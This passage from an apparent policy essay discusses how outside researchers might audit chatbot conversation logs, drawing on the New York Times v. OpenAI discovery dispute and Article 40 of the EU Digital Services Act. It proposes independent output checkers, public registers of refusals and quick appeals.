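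The Times's claim goes too far, because automatic redaction misses details and experiments have identified people from what remains. But OpenAI's comparison with AOL is also weak. AOL posted its records online for anyone to study, whereas a lawyer who tried to identify a ChatGPT user would risk punishment by a judge.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider summarises his reasoning. He accepted that three safeguards together were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. He also agreed that conversations with no trace of the publishers' articles could be relevant, because OpenAI's defence of fair use (a rule that allows some copying without permission) depends partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. He found no rule requiring the least intrusive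 method.

Data Privacy + Security Insider adds that when a company offers to run the searches itself, it keeps control of the tools and the matching rules, and the other side can't check whether the results are complete. This applies to any audit. A search for a newspaper's name, for instance, would miss a reply that copied an article without naming the paper. Similarly, a safety researcher who asked a developer to search for "suicide" would miss people who never used the word.

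A secure research environment allows a compromise between the two positions. The publishers' experts could run their own searches on all 20 million conversations, then read only the matches and a small random sample of the rest. OpenAI's arrangement moves partly in this direction. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it has complied with the order, under access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

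### The dispute since January 2026

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. A safety auditor would also want logs from before a fix, since later conversations can't show how bad the problem had been.

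On 9 July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Their motion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), alleges a two-year effort to hide the company's ability to search its training data and logs. The publishers say they learned of this when their lawyers questioned an OpenAI employee for a second time, but the public version of the motion blacks out what the employee admitted. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the allegations were "blatantly false", according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026).

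Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* describes the publishers' allegation that OpenAI's redaction software masked the names of news outlets and journalists, which made the logs harder to search. If so, the masking may have been accidental, because redaction tools treat a journalist's byline like any other name. Even an accident would be a reason not to let the company under study decide alone what counts as an identifying detail.

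*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported at the start of November that the publishers and OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main questions without a trial.

In a lawsuit, a court rather than the developer decides what outsiders may see, which no voluntary programme offers. But few researchers could use this route. About 20 months passed between the publishers' first request and Judge Stein's ruling, and O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies. A court also orders only what a particular case needs, and the protective order limits what the lawyers can tell anyone else. A consultant who noticed that ChatGPT often gave dangerous medical advice, for example, couldn't simply publish a paper about it.

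Plaintiffs also have interests. OpenAI says that the publishers cited a key study without disclosing that their lawyers had funded it, and that the publishers withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion. Disclosure rules should therefore cover the people who ask for data as well as the company that holds it.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has created a route to company data that requires neither an invitation nor a lawsuit. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. They may use it to study systemic risks in the EU, including threats to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. The European Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The procedure works as follows:

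1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure, and commit to publishing her results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve her. For many large technology companies this is Ireland's regulator.
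3. The regulator sends the company a request and specifies how it must give access. For sensitive data, this can be a secure processing environment, which is essentially a trusted research environment (TRE).
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs.
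5. The regulator decides on those changes within another 15 days.

The company can argue that data contains trade secrets, but the regulator makes the decision. The law's preamble says that a company's commercial interests should not lead to researchers being refused data they need. Privacy is not a listed objection, because the regulator is supposed to deal with it when choosing the form of access. This is a much better division of responsibility than any of the voluntary arrangements.

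Article 40 doesn't settle who checks the results. If the company runs the secure environment, it could decide which tables are released, and the conflict of interest would return at the last step. The regulator can avoid this by naming an outside checker when it sets the conditions for access.

The law's coverage is a bigger problem for research on chatbots. Article 40 applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot can be covered as part of such a service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of Grok, the chatbot built into X. A standalone chatbot needs its own designation, and the duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, and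 at the end of that year the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

Designating ChatGPT as a search engine might also leave out the conversations that researchers studying emotional dependence would mostly need. The law defines a search engine by its ability to search websites, so OpenAI could argue that its duties cover a conversation in which ChatGPT looks up a clinic but not one in which the user confides in it.

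Early experience with a simpler part of Article 40, the part covering public posts, suggests that companies won't always cooperate. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Private chats are far more sensitive than public posts, so companies will have more grounds to object and will get more sympathy when they do.

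### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping control, apart from any wish to hide bad news. One is that providing access takes a lot of work. OpenAI had to retrieve, unpack, process and de-identify 20 million conversations for one lawsuit, and Anthropic found that its pilot took considerable staff time. A company that had to do this for every applicant would need a permanent department.

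Outsiders should ask for evidence when a company says its logs are difficult to search. The publishers now dispute OpenAI's claim that it couldn't easily search its logs. An independent engineer who could inspect the storage system for a few days under a confidentiality agreement would probably settle such a question faster than lawyers exchanging letters for two years.

Security is a stronger argument. OpenAI describes itself as one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and every extra person with access or copy of the data gives attackers another way in. This is a good reason to have researchers work where the data is held, as in a trusted research environment (TRE), but a much weaker reason to let the company decide what they can publish, because publishing a checked table of 20 numbers doesn't put its servers at risk.

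Giving researchers access to chats may also weaken users' trust. OpenAI told the court that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters and to ask about their immigration status. If they think strangers will read these chats, they may stop asking, and some will lose help they need. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which users accuse OpenAI of misleading people about outside companies that review their conversations. A developer that gives researchers access could face similar claims unless its privacy policy clearly allows it.

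Critics reply that a company so worried about privacy should keep less data. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. That is a fair criticism of the company, but an auditor can't study records that no longer exist. OpenAI's longer-term plan raises the same difficulty. It says it is developing encryption that would stop even its own staff from reading ChatGPT messages, with automated systems to detect dangers and a small team to review only the most serious cases. Users would gain a great deal of privacy, but outside researchers would have no readable log and would have to test the automated systems instead, for example with invented conversations.

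### An independent checker

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the data holder check the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals by about 45 researchers at universities, think tanks and audit organisations, includes many safeguards that would suit output checking, though it doesn't deal with that specifically. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises accounting firms and able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

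For deployment logs, the checker could work for a university, a statistical office or a regulator, and review results inside the developer's environment. The developer would see each result at the same time as the checker and have, say, ten working days to object. The checker would decide objections about privacy and pass other objections to a security specialist or an arbitrator. If the developer didn't object in time, the result would be released.

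In the European prototype for phone records, three parties had to sign code before it could run. This works well for preventing a harmful analysis, but applying the same rule to the release of results would let the developer veto them. It is safer to require every party's agreement before a study can use the records, then let a party block the findings only if it has a good reason.

An outside checker could also be too strict. Because she gets all the blame for a leak but no credit for a useful finding, she may refuse to release any output she has doubts about. Researchers therefore need a way to challenge her decisions as well as the developer's.

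Output checking is affordable, since OpenSAFELY's checkers need only about 20 hours a month for 40 requests. But if the developer hires the checker directly, the checker may worry about losing the contract. To avoid this, several developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose who checks each study.

### A public register, written reasons and appeals

A register of requests and refusals would reveal selective approval. Each entry could give the research question, the applicant's institution, the decision, the reason and the number of days it took. If a developer had refused 2 of 40 requests about work but 9 of 12 about self-harm, journalists and regulators could ask why the rates differed. EU rules already require regulators to publish an overview of each Article 40 request they send to a company, but not of the applications they reject.

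A register can't include studies that researchers never propose because they expect a refusal. It should cover results that a developer delays or trims, as well as those it blocks. It should also give separate figures for each reason, which Anthropic did not do for its pilot.

Written reasons make each decision open to challenge. A useful reason includes the sentence or number at issue, who could be harmed and how, and a change that would make it publishable. A researcher who is told "only four accounts mention this medicine, so merge it with the category above" can fix the problem the same day, which she couldn't do if told only "withheld for privacy." If the reason is itself sensitive, the developer can give it to the checker in confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for whole reports, in which the public gets a redacted version and company boards, and in some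 cases regulators, get the full text.

An appeal has to be quick, or a developer can keep a result from being released just by waiting. The 15-day limits in Article 40 are a sensible model. Even the US court took only about two months after the order to hear OpenAI's objection. Whoever hears the appeal needs access to the unredacted result and the power to release it, since without that power their decision is only advisory.

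### Moving the logs to another host

A more drastic remedy is to have a university or statistical office store the sample. The developer could not then see researchers' queries, slow their work or close the environment after a bad result. Researchers could also keep their search terms secret. The publishers refused to negotiate search terms with OpenAI partly to keep theirs secret.

But a second copy of the logs gives attackers another target, and the UK Biobank breach showed that a respected research body can lose control of records too. A new host also can't tell whether the developer has left anything out of the sample.

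It is probably better to leave the conversations on the developer's servers but give an outside body control over access and release. That body would keep the list of approved researchers, draw the sample from a full index of conversations, and hold the keys needed to release results. The publishers suing OpenAI did something similar when they, rather than the company, chose nearly 20 million conversations for their sample. They chose from a list of metadata that OpenAI had given them, which contained no names or messages.
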